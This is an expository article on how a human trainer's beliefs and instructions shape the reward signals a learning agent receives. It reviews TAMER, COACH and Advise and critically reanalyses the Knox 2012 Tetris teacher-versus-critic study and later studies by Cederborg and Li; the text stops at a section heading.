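# How a Human Teacher's Beliefs About a Learning Agent Affect What It Learns

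## Learning from a human teacher, and how a study of it can mislead

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people show a computer system what it should do by rewarding, correcting, comparing or demonstrating behaviour. Researchers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. It exists largely because goals are hard to write down. Most people can recognise a helpful answer or a careful driver, but few could turn either into a formula.

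The people who supply the signals may have different beliefs about what they are doing. One may think she is teaching a beginner, another that he is grading a finished product, and a third that she is playing a game that trains nothing. *Teacher framing* is what the instructions and setting lead a person to believe about their role, the learner and how their input will be used. If framing changes the signals, it may also change the goal that the system infers from them.

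### A robot, a rug and a cup of coffee

A robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk, with a pale rug on the floor between them. The robot is the *agent*. At each moment it is in some *state*, here the square of floor it stands on, and it picks an *action*, here a step in one direction. After each step it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Every step gives −1, with a further −4 for stepping onto the rug and +10 for reaching the desk. The straight route takes three steps, the second onto the rug, and gives rewards of −1, −5 and 9. The detour around the rug takes five steps and gives four rewards of −1, then 9. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, which is 3 for the straight route and 5 for the detour.

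*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. This version adds a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on. The detour still has the higher return, 2.47 against 1.79 for the straight route. With γ = 0.5, the straight route has the higher return, −1.25 against −1.31. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

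The robot avoids the rug only because someone included a penalty for crossing it in the reward function. Without that penalty, the straight route returns 7 and the detour returns 5, so the robot always carries the coffee across the rug. *Reward learning* is meant to avoid such omissions by inferring the reward function from what people do.

### Three kinds of human input

With *evaluative feedback*, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The trainer must be able to judge the task but doesn't need to be able to do it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares several algorithms that interpret the same signal differently. For example, a trainer might praise the detour ten times and then go silent because the robot has clearly learned it. TAMER, an early and influential method, treats the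 signal as a reward for that action in that state, so if the program records silence as a neutral 0, the detour's estimated reward starts to fall. COACH, a later method, interprets the signal as "better or worse than what you usually do now", which means praise should become less frequent as the agent improves. A third method, Advise, assumes that the trainer is correct with some fixed probability and counts "right" and "wrong" labels, so silence doesn't change its count.

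The survey describes tests in which these algorithms learned from simulated feedback. Whether they settled on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind they assumed. According to the survey, instructions to human trainers can also change the kind of feedback they give.

A *comparison* requires less of the person, who sees two short stretches of behaviour, often one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward function that makes those picks likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, the person usually compares two answers to the same request.

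In a *demonstration*, the person carries out the task. An algorithm can copy the person's action in each state, which is called behavioural cloning. It can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best, and then train an agent on that reward.

### The human model

All these methods of inferring a reward need an assumption about how a goal turns into a button press, a choice or a performance. This is the *human model*. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave it a common form, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same form for six types of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat any input as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a reward. In the simplest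 case, a person whose goal is the reward function *r* then chooses option *c* with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in *C*. The number β describes how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random; as β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. The learner runs the formula backwards by Bayes' rule, shifting belief towards reward functions that make the observed choices likely.

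For a comparison, *C* contains the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have taken. Nobody writes that set down, and Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner may get it wrong. Suppose a guest walks around a rug because a chair blocks the straight path. If the learner assumes the straight path was available, it may infer that the guest prefers to avoid the rug, though the guest's choice doesn't show that.

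Experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so the model lets a "+1" stand for the path the robot took and a "−1" for the path the trainer expected it to take. The formula therefore depends on what the trainer believes about the learner. If a trainer is told that the robot is a clumsy beginner, they will expect a worse path, and may praise the same wobbly walk round the rug that they would otherwise have scolded, even though their wishes about the rug have not changed.

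In general, the algorithm assumes P(input | goal), while people respond according to P(input | goal, framing). The framing may lead people to think their input matters and so take more care, which raises β. It may lead them to believe that some options are off limits, which shrinks *C*, or to mean something different by a press than the meaning ψ assigns to it. The framing may also add a motive, such as a wish to be polite.

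### How a 70% lean becomes a goal

Suppose a language model offers two answers to a question, one polite and one blunt. They are equally good, and the people who compare them have no preference about which the system should give. The instructions, however, present the task as a chat with a sensitive assistant, and under that framing people choose the polite answer 70% of the time. With β = 1, the comparison model reduces to a logistic curve:

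P(polite) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(polite) − r(blunt).

The value of *d* that fits a 70% choice rate is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The true gap is 0.

An agent that maximises this reward always gives the polite answer when the two are otherwise equal, even though people chose it only 70% of the time, unless something else in the training prevents this. The error also affects pairs in which one answer is better. If the blunt answer to another question is really better by 0.5 on the same scale, but the framing again favours politeness by 0.85, people pick the blunt answer only about 41% of the time, and the learned reward ranks the worse answer first.

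More data of the same sort will not help, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap narrows around the wrong number. It runs from about 0.71 to 0.98 after 1,000 comparisons and from about 0.80 to 0.89 after 10,000. Checking the model's fit will not reveal the error either, because the model reproduces the 70% exactly. A real preference of 0.85 with no framing effect predicts the same choices as a framing effect of 0.85 with no real preference, and so does any combination of the two that adds up to 0.85. If a second group worked under a different framing and split evenly, that would show that the choices depend on the framing. Someone would still have to argue about which framing brought out what people want.

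*Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always used the standard formula above. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one irrationality and another. For example, a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because the one at the far end of the grid is beyond that range. Under the standard model, the same walk can be explained only if the near reward is not much smaller than the far one.

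For demonstrations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the reward. However, it also shows that under an added assumption about the shape of the human policy, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. In its experiments, better human models consistently gave better rewards. Neither paper varied what people believed about their role, so the two papers make harm from framing plausible, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

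### Person, feedback, behaviour

An instruction given to the teacher can affect the trained agent by changing the teacher, and then the feedback the teacher gives. An experiment can look for an effect at any of these stages, so each study should be checked for whether the instruction changed the person, whether it changed the feedback, and whether it changed the learned behaviour.

Trainers who think they are teaching may feel more responsible but still give the same feedback. Even if their feedback changes, the agent's behavior may not. For example, if stronger feedback doubles every learned reward, both positive and negative, the best policy stays the same. In the example of the two answers, raising the share of polite choices from 55% to 70% widens the learned gap from 0.20 to 0.85 but leaves the same answer on top, whereas a shift from 49% to 51% reverses the order. The size of a change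 in feedback is therefore a poor predictor of how the agent's behavior will change, and researchers can only find out by training an agent on each set of feedback.

### Four ways for a conclusion to fail

Each of the three questions is about cause and effect. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook on experiments, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a trainer cannot both hear and not hear an instruction before her first session. Researchers therefore use another group of trainers to estimate the outcome they can't observe.

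Such a study might have 30 people train the coffee robot. The researcher would tell 15 that their feedback will train the robot and the other 15 that their feedback will go into a written report. The book's chapter on *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* distinguishes four kinds of validity and treats them as properties of conclusions; a good design does not guarantee any of them.

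*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether framing and feedback vary together, and how strongly. With 15 people in each group, a standard test would detect a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) only about one time in four. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 64 people per group. A null result from the small study is therefore weak evidence that framing has no effect. Shadish and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting such a result as "no effect" and prefer an estimate of the effect's size with a confidence interval, which shows how large an effect the data still allow. False positives are also easy to produce. If each of the 30 trainers presses a button 200 times, the 6,000 presses are not independent, because one person's presses resemble each other, and an analysis that treats them as independent is more likely to find a difference where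 none exists. And a researcher who tests twenty true null hypotheses at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the framing caused the difference. If one group came on Monday and the other on Tuesday, after a software update had made the robot quicker, the update could have caused the difference instead. Randomly assigning trainers to groups on both days prevents this problem, but dropout can still bias the comparison. If bored trainers drop out of the report group, those who remain are keener than average, and this alone will make their feedback differ from the other group's.

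Even if the difference is real and the instruction caused it, the researcher may have misnamed the cause or the effect, which is a problem of *construct validity*. The instruction about training may also have told people that the robot improves with practice, and that information, rather than any sense of being a teacher, may have changed their behavior. Or the trainers may have skimmed the sentence and believed nothing in particular, which a manipulation check can catch by asking participants what they understood. Shadish and colleagues add that when a treatment given at a low level has no effect, the researcher can conclude only that the weak version had no effect. One line of text on a screen is a weak way to make people believe they are teachers. The outcome can also be misnamed, as when a researcher counts presses as "teaching effort" although confused people press more.

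*External validity* concerns whether the result holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures. A finding about volunteers and a coffee robot may not hold for paid annotators who compare a chatbot's answers, or even for the same volunteers with a learner that uses praise as COACH does instead of as TAMER does. The textbook's example is an American job-training experiment for adults with intellectual disabilities, in which only 5% of those invited volunteered, and the researchers then screened out two thirds of the volunteers. People who sign up online to train a robot are also self-selected.

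### When participants guess the purpose

*Demand characteristics* threaten construct validity and are a particular problem for research on framing. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, gave this name to "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". He argued that participants try to work out what a study is for and then try to be a "good subject" who helps it succeed.

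Orne's illustrations were, by his own account, informal, with three or four people in a group. When acquaintances agreed to do him a favour and were then asked for five push-ups, they asked "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment responded to the same request with "Where?" Other participants received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a more careful study, people sat for four hours in a well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. A control group of ten had no button and knew that they were controls. Neither group underwent any deprivation, yet 13 of 14 measures differed in the direction Orne had predicted, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level.

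Suppose a trainer is told that her feedback will teach the coffee robot. She may guess that the researcher hopes for plentiful, encouraging feedback, and provide it. The robot may well learn something different as a result, but the cause is her wish to please the researcher, which an annotator at work may not share. A drug trial can use a placebo to hold many cues about what the researcher wants constant while the drug varies. In a framing study, these cues are hard to separate from the treatment, because the treatment is itself a message about what the participant is there to do.

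Orne thought it futile to look for an experiment without demand characteristics and proposed ways to gauge them. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, though both have a reason to avoid the subject, since a participant who guessed right may spoil the data. Researchers can also show the robot and instructions to new people from the same pool, describe the whole procedure, and ask how they would respond, without having them do the training. If these people predict the difference found among the real trainers, the cues alone could explain it, though Orne considered this an approximation rather than proof. He also suspected that very obvious cues backfire, because participants who see exactly what the researcher wants overcorrect in trying to be honest. Some trainers may then go along with the cues while others resist them, and their effects can cancel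 out in the average.

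## The 2012 Tetris experiment on teaching and critiquing

The most direct test of whether a teacher's role matters used the computer game Tetris. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) told some students that they were teaching a program to play and others that they were critiquing a recording of a program that was learning. Both groups were actually training a live learner. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well the resulting programs played.

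### How the learner used key presses

A Tetris player steers falling pieces of different shapes to form complete lines across the board. A complete line disappears, and the game ends when the stack grows too high. The version in this study had no points and did not speed up, so the aim was to clear as many lines as possible.

The learner was TAMER, which treats a person's signal as a score for one action in one state. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it so that people who cannot program could train an agent. In Tetris, an action is the final position of a piece, and the program repeats these steps:

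1. When a piece appears, the program considers every place it could land. It describes each placement by 46 numbers, or *features*, which record how the placement would change the board.
2. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the feedback it predicts from the trainer.
3. It chooses the placement with the highest prediction. This is *greedy* choice.
4. While the next piece falls, the trainer can judge the placement just made. One key is positive and one negative, and repeated presses strengthen the signal, giving a whole number from −4 to 4.
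5. If that number is not 0, the program adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to what the trainer gave.

If *w* is the list of weights, *f* the features of the placement and *h* the trainer's number, the adjustment is

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f,

where α is a small step size. Suppose one feature counts the covered gaps that a placement creates, and all weights start at 0. A piece leaves two gaps and the trainer presses the negative key three times. The program predicted 0 and got −3, so with α = 0.01 the weight on gaps moves by 0.01 × (−3) × 2, or −0.06. From then on every gap lowers the predicted feedback by 0.06, and the program will avoid gaps if nothing else separates two placements.

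TAMER does not add up rewards over time. It in effect uses a discount factor of 0, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who punishes a placement has already considered the trouble it will cause later. The program also does not experiment on purpose. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad placement, its predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another placement, and the program tries that one instead. When the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. So in this version of TAMER, stopping praise for a good move does not lower its predicted feedback towards 0.

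TAMER is an early method. In Knox and Stone's test, nine people trained Tetris programs that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the other algorithms in the comparison cleared at most five. The best of those algorithms later reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later methods. Advise (2013) and COACH (2017) treated feedback as information about the policy, and Deep TAMER (2018) replaced the simple weighted sum with a deep neural network that can learn from screen pixels. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converted numerical feedback into comparisons between moments close together in time, because people's standards drift as they watch. Results from TAMER may not hold for these later learners, which use the same key presses differently.

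### Teachers and critics

The students were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. Knox and colleagues randomly assigned each one a role and gave everyone a short practice period. They later excluded two people for giving no feedback and two for stopping early. That left 27 teachers, who knew the program learned from their feedback, and 30 critics, who believed they were judging a recording.

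The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Most expected teachers to cut back sharply on feedback once the program seemed to be playing reasonably well, and the program to stop improving as a result, while critics would keep judging every move. Most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's 2009 study had similarly stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the program any better. If the critics produced better players, designers might have to fool people into giving enough feedback.

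The rival prediction was that teachers would be more engaged and attentive because their feedback had consequences, so they would give more feedback and train better players. Both effects could also occur, in different people or at different times, and cancel out in an average.

Knox and colleagues divided the first 720 placements into nine blocks of 80 and measured how often the person gave feedback in each. At the end of each block, they copied the program's weights, froze the copy, and had the frozen program play 20 games. They measured performance as the average number of lines it cleared. Freezing the weights kept learning during the test games from affecting the result. The study measured learned behaviour as well as feedback, whereas many later studies of framing measure only feedback.

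Teachers and critics did not differ significantly in feedback frequency (all p > 0.60) or performance (all p > 0.33), either overall or in how these changed from block to block. The change over time matters because teachers who started out keen and then relaxed could have matched the critics on average.

Knox and colleagues also calculated a *Bayes factor* to measure the evidence for no difference. This is the probability of the data if the true difference is zero, divided by the probability of the data if there is a difference, with its size drawn from a stated range. The Bayes factor was 4.28 for performance at the end of training and 4.67 for feedback frequency. Someone who initially thought "no difference" and "some difference" equally likely would end up about 81% confident of no difference in performance and 82% confident of no difference in feedback frequency. By a common convention,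 a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence. The researchers concluded that the two roles had similar effects.

### Effects the study could have missed

With 27 and 30 people, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(1/27 + 1/30) ≈ 0.265

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which comes to 0.74 standard deviations. That is a large effect. It would put the average member of one group above roughly 77% of the other. If the role had shifted feedback by half a standard deviation, the study would have detected it a little less than half the time, and it would have detected a shift of 0.2 only about one time in eight.

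The Bayes factors may not settle this worry, because they depend on what "some difference" means. Knox and colleagues defined it with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, centred on zero with a width of 1. This assumes that any effect has an even chance of being larger than one standard deviation in either direction, which would be very large. Data that show a difference between these extremes will favour no effect, even if a modest effect exists.

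There is also a ceiling. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *Conditional equivalence testing*, print the formula for this kind of Bayes factor with two groups. If the two averages are exactly equal, it reduces to

1 / (2 · e^(m/2) · Q(√m)), where m = r² · n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂).

Here *r* is the width of the curve, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and *Q* is the area under the standard normal curve above a given point. With *r* = 1 and groups of 27 and 30, *m* is 14.2 and the formula gives 5.0. The Bayes factor could not have been higher than this even if teachers and critics had matched exactly, and the published values are close to the maximum for a study of this size.

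Knox and colleagues chose a width of 1, the usual default at the time, because it was recommended. *A Bayesian bird's eye view*, a reanalysis of replication studies in social psychology, calls this width the "wide prior" and gives about 0.707 as the modern default. JASP, a free statistics program, uses the same modern value, according to *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test*. The table shows how much the choice of width matters. The row for width 1 gives the published Bayes factors, and the other two rows are recalculated from the group differences those factors imply.

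| Width of the curve | Highest possible value | Performance | Feedback frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| 0.707 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Under today's default, the evidence is still just above 3. For someone who expects any effect of a one-line instruction to be small, the data are almost uninformative.

Knox and colleagues show the differences between the groups only in graphs, but their size can be roughly estimated from the published Bayes factors. A factor of 4.28 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations in performance, and 4.67 to a gap of about 0.11 in feedback frequency. Which group was ahead can't be determined from the factors. The 95% confidence interval for performance runs from about 0.37 standard deviations in one direction to 0.69 in the other. For frequency, it runs from about 0.43 in one direction to 0.64 in the other.

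Campbell and Gustafson propose a way to report such results. The researcher decides in advance on a margin within which a difference counts as negligible. If the confidence interval lies wholly inside that margin, the result is *negative*, meaning there is evidence that the groups are practically equal. If the interval extends beyond the margin but still includes zero, the result is *inconclusive*. Suppose the margin is half a standard deviation, which is generous. At a 5% error rate, both Tetris results are inconclusive. At a 10% rate, the result for feedback frequency is negative, and the result for performance is almost exactly on the boundary between negative and inconclusive. With a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, groups of this size could not produce a negative result at either rate, however alike they were.

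All these calculations treat the Tetris scores as if they clustered around an average, but they probably did not. Knox and colleagues give the spread only for the paper's second experiment, on agents that misbehave, which used the same learner and the same kind of students. Most people in that experiment trained either a competent player or one that cleared almost no lines. By the ninth test, 23 of 79 programs cleared at most one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20.

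If the critique experiment had a similar spread, the average number of lines mainly reflected how many people in each group succeeded. Groups of 27 and 30 are too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference in success rates. If 60% of critics succeeded, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if at least about 90% of teachers succeeded, or at most about 24%. And if the role made successful trainers somewhat better, the much larger gap between success and failure would have hidden the improvement.

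### Did the critics believe that it was a recording?

Knox and colleagues report no manipulation check, such as asking the critics whether they believed they were watching a recording or asking the teachers whether they felt like teachers. The abstract of Knox's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, which includes the same experiment, describes the manipulation as "changing their perceived role", but in the paper Knox and colleagues only assume that the trainers perceived their roles as intended.

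There is reason to doubt it in this case, because the critics' program was really learning from them. A student who punished every piece that left a gap would have seen the program start to avoid gaps a few moves later. The students had been told to expect a learning program, so improvement alone would not have revealed that they were training it, but improvement that followed their own key presses might have. Some critics may have worked out that they were teaching, and others may have started acting like teachers without thinking about it.

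The teachers could have had the opposite problem. They were told in one sentence that their feedback mattered, and then they judged about 700 falling pieces. If they became absorbed in that routine, the sentence may have had little influence on them by the end. In either case, the two groups would have had nearly the same experience, and the comparison would show only that a weak instruction had little effect.

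### A role that made no difference, or a learner that hid it

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Either the role had little or no effect on people's feedback, or it did affect the feedback and TAMER was robust to the change.

The frequency result supports the idea that feedback did not change, but frequency doesn't measure which moves people rewarded or punished. A critic who punishes every bad move and ignores the good ones may give feedback as often as a teacher who does the reverse. The researchers found that people gave more reward than punishment in every condition of both experiments. They do not report whether the balance differed between teachers and critics, or whether one group was stricter, more consistent or quicker to respond.

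TAMER could well have hidden some differences between the teachers' and critics' feedback. It always picks the placement with the highest predicted feedback, so only the order of the predictions affects what it does. If teachers gave feedback twice as strong as critics did for every move, without reaching the limit of 4, that order would stay the same and so would the number of lines cleared.

TAMER also ignores silence, which often carries meaning. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. In 125 of the 227 cases they counted, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually stayed silent after wrong ones, so silence meant "no". A learner that took account of such habits reached a fully correct policy in 53% of training sessions,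 compared with 17% for one that ignored silence, as TAMER does. If being a teacher changes what people mean by silence, a learner like Loftin and colleagues' might learn something different from teachers than from critics, but TAMER would not.

Loftin and colleagues summarise the Tetris result as "little difference in a trainer's feedback" between the two roles. That summary is broader than the evidence, which covers how often people gave feedback but not what they rewarded. The experiment also cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because each person shaped the play they then judged, so a teacher and a critic soon saw different boards. To separate a change in judgement from a change in the play being judged, researchers would need people in both roles to label the same behaviour.

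Knox and colleagues concluded that, under either explanation, designers of learning agents do not need to deceive the people who train the agents. They considered such deception ethically questionable even if it worked, and their results suggested that designers could tell trainers the truth and still get the best performance.

Honesty with trainers is a reasonable default that doesn't need strong evidence. It is justified on other grounds, so anyone who proposes to mislead trainers has to justify doing so, and the experiment provides no support for that. The claim that honesty doesn't reduce performance is harder to support. The confidence interval for performance is consistent with honest instructions being worse by more than half a standard deviation, or better by as much, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a designer who cares a great deal about performance.

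### "If you feel it is necessary"

The critics and teachers pressed the keys very often. Their instructions began "If it has made a [good/bad] move, press", which more or less meant judging every piece. A person who follows that rule will press at nearly the same rate whatever they think their role is, so the wording may have hidden an effect of role on how often people pressed.

To address this problem, Knox and colleagues changed the wording for their second experiment to "If you feel it is necessary to [reward/punish] it, press". They hoped people would give less feedback and have more freedom to set their own pace, so that differences between conditions could appear. One group of 19 people in the new experiment knew they were teaching and had the same greedy learner as before. This group gave feedback less often than the 27 teachers in the critique experiment.

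Changing a few words in the instructions may have had an effect that changing the trainer's role did not. Under the old wording, trainers press a key to report on a move, whereas under the new wording they press one to intervene when the program seems to need it, so a good move that needs no encouragement gets no press. In the human model, the absence of a key press therefore means something different under the new wording.

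But this comparison is between two experiments, and nobody randomly assigned students to the old or new wording. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as when in the year they took part or who volunteered. The researchers report no statistical test of the drop. They also changed two things at once, replacing "good" and "bad" with "reward" and "punish" and adding the appeal to necessity. Punishing a program may feel harsher than calling its move bad, and that alone could make people hold back. Knox and colleagues do not compare how well the programs from the two experiments played, so it is unknown whether the new wording changed what TAMER learned.

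A better-controlled study of instructions came three years later. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge videos of Pac-Man, a maze game in which a character eats pellets and avoids a ghost. Everyone saw the same recorded games, so both groups judged the same behaviour. The first instructions were open-ended and asked participants to press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Participants watched the same videos again, mirrored left to right so they would not seem familiar.

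The researchers gave each set of judgements to a learner that combined Advise, the method that counts "right" and "wrong" labels, with ordinary reinforcement learning from the game's score. They then measured the learner's average score over 1,000 games of learning. On the harder of the two boards, it averaged 354 with no teacher and 413 with feedback from people given the open-ended instructions. It averaged 410 with feedback from people who believed that silence meant disapproval, but only 371 when they believed it meant approval, which removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. The order was the same on the other board, but the gaps were smaller.

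The likely reason is that the instructions told people in the approval group to press "correct" only when they were sure an action was the best one. They could leave reasonable moves without comment, and a learner that counted only key presses lost that information. The learner's scores improved when Cederborg and colleagues had it treat silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. Part of that gain came from the videos, which showed better-than-random moves, so approving all of them was already useful.

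In this experiment, people's beliefs about the learner did affect what it learned, although the instructions also told them outright which key to press and when. The size of the effect is less certain than the reported figures suggest. Cederborg and colleagues give a margin of about 5 points either way for the score of 371, but they calculated it from 390 runs, 30 for each of 13 people, as if the runs were independent. They also assigned people to groups by matching them on skill and on how much feedback they gave, not at random, and the open-ended instructions always came first. That order doesn't affect the comparison between the two beliefs about silence, which still shows a gap of 39 points on the harder board.

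## Trainers who see scores, compete, or have their faces read

A trainer's beliefs about a learner also depend on what the screen shows. Guangliang Li, a computer scientist then at the University of Amsterdam, and colleagues ran a series of studies in which everyone knew they were training a live TAMER agent. In Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiment, changing the trainer's role had made no significant difference. Li's group kept the role the same and changed the information shown beside the game. In one study, they also changed what people believed about how their faces would be used. Trainers often gave more feedback as a result, but the evidence that they produced better agents is much weaker.

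### A graph of performance or a graph of uncertainty

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes the first study, in which volunteers trained Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group saw only the game. The second group also saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the third saw a similar graph of the agent's "uncertainty" about each placement. Of the 70 people who signed up, the researchers dropped 19 who either never started or trained more than one agent because they came back under the wrong ID.

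The uncertainty bar measured how unfamiliar the current board was:

U = 0.55·d₁ + 0.30·d₂ + 0.15·d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. After a key press, the current board itself joins that set, so d₁ becomes 0 and the bar drops. It drops equally for praise and for punishment, and for a careful judgement and a careless one. Li and colleagues chose this measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible. The learning algorithm made no use of it.

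The table compares each graph with the control group. The last row gives the average over 20 test games per agent.

| | Control | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | | 220% more (p < 0.02) | 128% more (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | | 565% more (p < 0.01) | 274% more (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | | 165% more (p = 0.034) | 390% more (p = 0.016) |
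| Lines per game, final agent | 926.5 | 1241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

These p values are one-tailed, so they cover differences in one direction only. A two-sided test would double them. The extra key presses under the uncertainty graph would then still be significant at the 5% level, but those under the performance graph would narrowly miss it.

The abstract says that performance "increases only" when trainers see performance information. The data can't support that, because the performance graph and the uncertainty graph could each have helped or harmed the agents. The p values imply a 95% confidence interval for the performance graph's effect that runs from about 700 fewer lines per game than the control group to about 1,300 more. For the uncertainty graph, the interval runs from about 1,100 fewer to about 500 more.

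Some of the extra training may also result from good play. A line has ten squares and a piece covers four, so a game in which the agent clears 1,000 lines lasts about 2,500 pieces. A trainer with a strong agent can watch for a long time without starting a new game. The performance-graph group pressed keys less than half as often per piece as the control group, while the uncertainty-graph group pressed them about a third more often.

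### Feedback given to lower a bar

The drop under the uncertainty graph, if real, needs explaining because those trainers gave by far the most feedback. Li and colleagues cite the management saying "you get what you measure" to explain it. People who watched a performance bar tried to raise it, while people who watched an uncertainty bar tried to lower it, which any key press would do.

To look for signs of this, the researchers plotted the boards on which people gave feedback. After the first 600 placements, trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider variety of boards than those who saw the performance graph, including many with the stack piled up in the middle. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who gave feedback on a narrower range of boards had better agents.

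*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, a later and longer account by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, adds a simulation. For each placement on which a control-group trainer had stayed silent, the researchers inserted random praise or punishment with some probability. They then trained new agents on the altered records. When they filled a quarter of the silences, the agents played about as badly as those of the real uncertainty group and had about the same average uncertainty.

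The match worsens over time. After the first 400 placements, filling half of the silences fits the recorded uncertainty better, but that much noise produces agents worse than the real ones. The simulation shows that careless key presses are a possible cause of the lower scores, without establishing that people pressed carelessly.

It does suggest how a display could affect what the agent learns. TAMER ignores silence, so a trainer with no opinion does no harm by giving no feedback. If the bar leads that trainer to press something, the program records an opinion the trainer doesn't have.

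Li and colleagues also gave trainers a personality questionnaire. In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on empathy trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they were trying to help a learner that looked confused. However, this was one of 24 correlations, and none is significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for multiple tests.

### Ranking trainers against one another

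The performance graph shows trainers whether their feedback is working, and it may also make them care more about the result. The first study can't separate these effects. A leaderboard comes closer to isolating motivation because it adds a rank to information trainers already have, but it also shows them what scores other people's agents have reached.

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, tried this with 85 people on Facebook. One group trained a Tetris agent with the plain game and another with the performance graph. A third also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against their friends' agents and those of everyone else using the app. A fourth had the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their standing while they were away.

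Both leaderboard groups trained for longer than the other two and gave feedback on more placements. Their agents also cleared more lines on average, but the 2014 paper shows this only in a graph, with no significance test. It also reports that people who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often had better final agents, with correlations of 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them. The leaderboard may have motivated them, but it is equally possible that people with good agents enjoyed looking at their rank, or that those who trained for longer had more time to look.

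The reported effect of notifications changed between publications. According to the first 2014 paper, notifications increased average training time but did not improve the agents. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), a paper on 85 participants from later that year, repeats this result and suggests it may be because some trainers were teaching a more complex behaviour suited to a different way of scoring the game. Many versions of Tetris, for example, give extra points for clearing several lines at once. A trainer who wanted those points would teach the agent to wait for the right piece, and the agent might clear fewer lines in total. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), again with 85 participants, reported that notifications did improve learning. It also reported that the agents of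 both leaderboard groups did better under a score that trainers could have been aiming for.

Whether notifications helped therefore seems to depend partly on which measure the researchers used. Choosing a measure after seeing the results risks a false positive, but a trainer can also teach the agent exactly what she wants and still appear to fail because the researcher is measuring something else.

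### Families at a science museum

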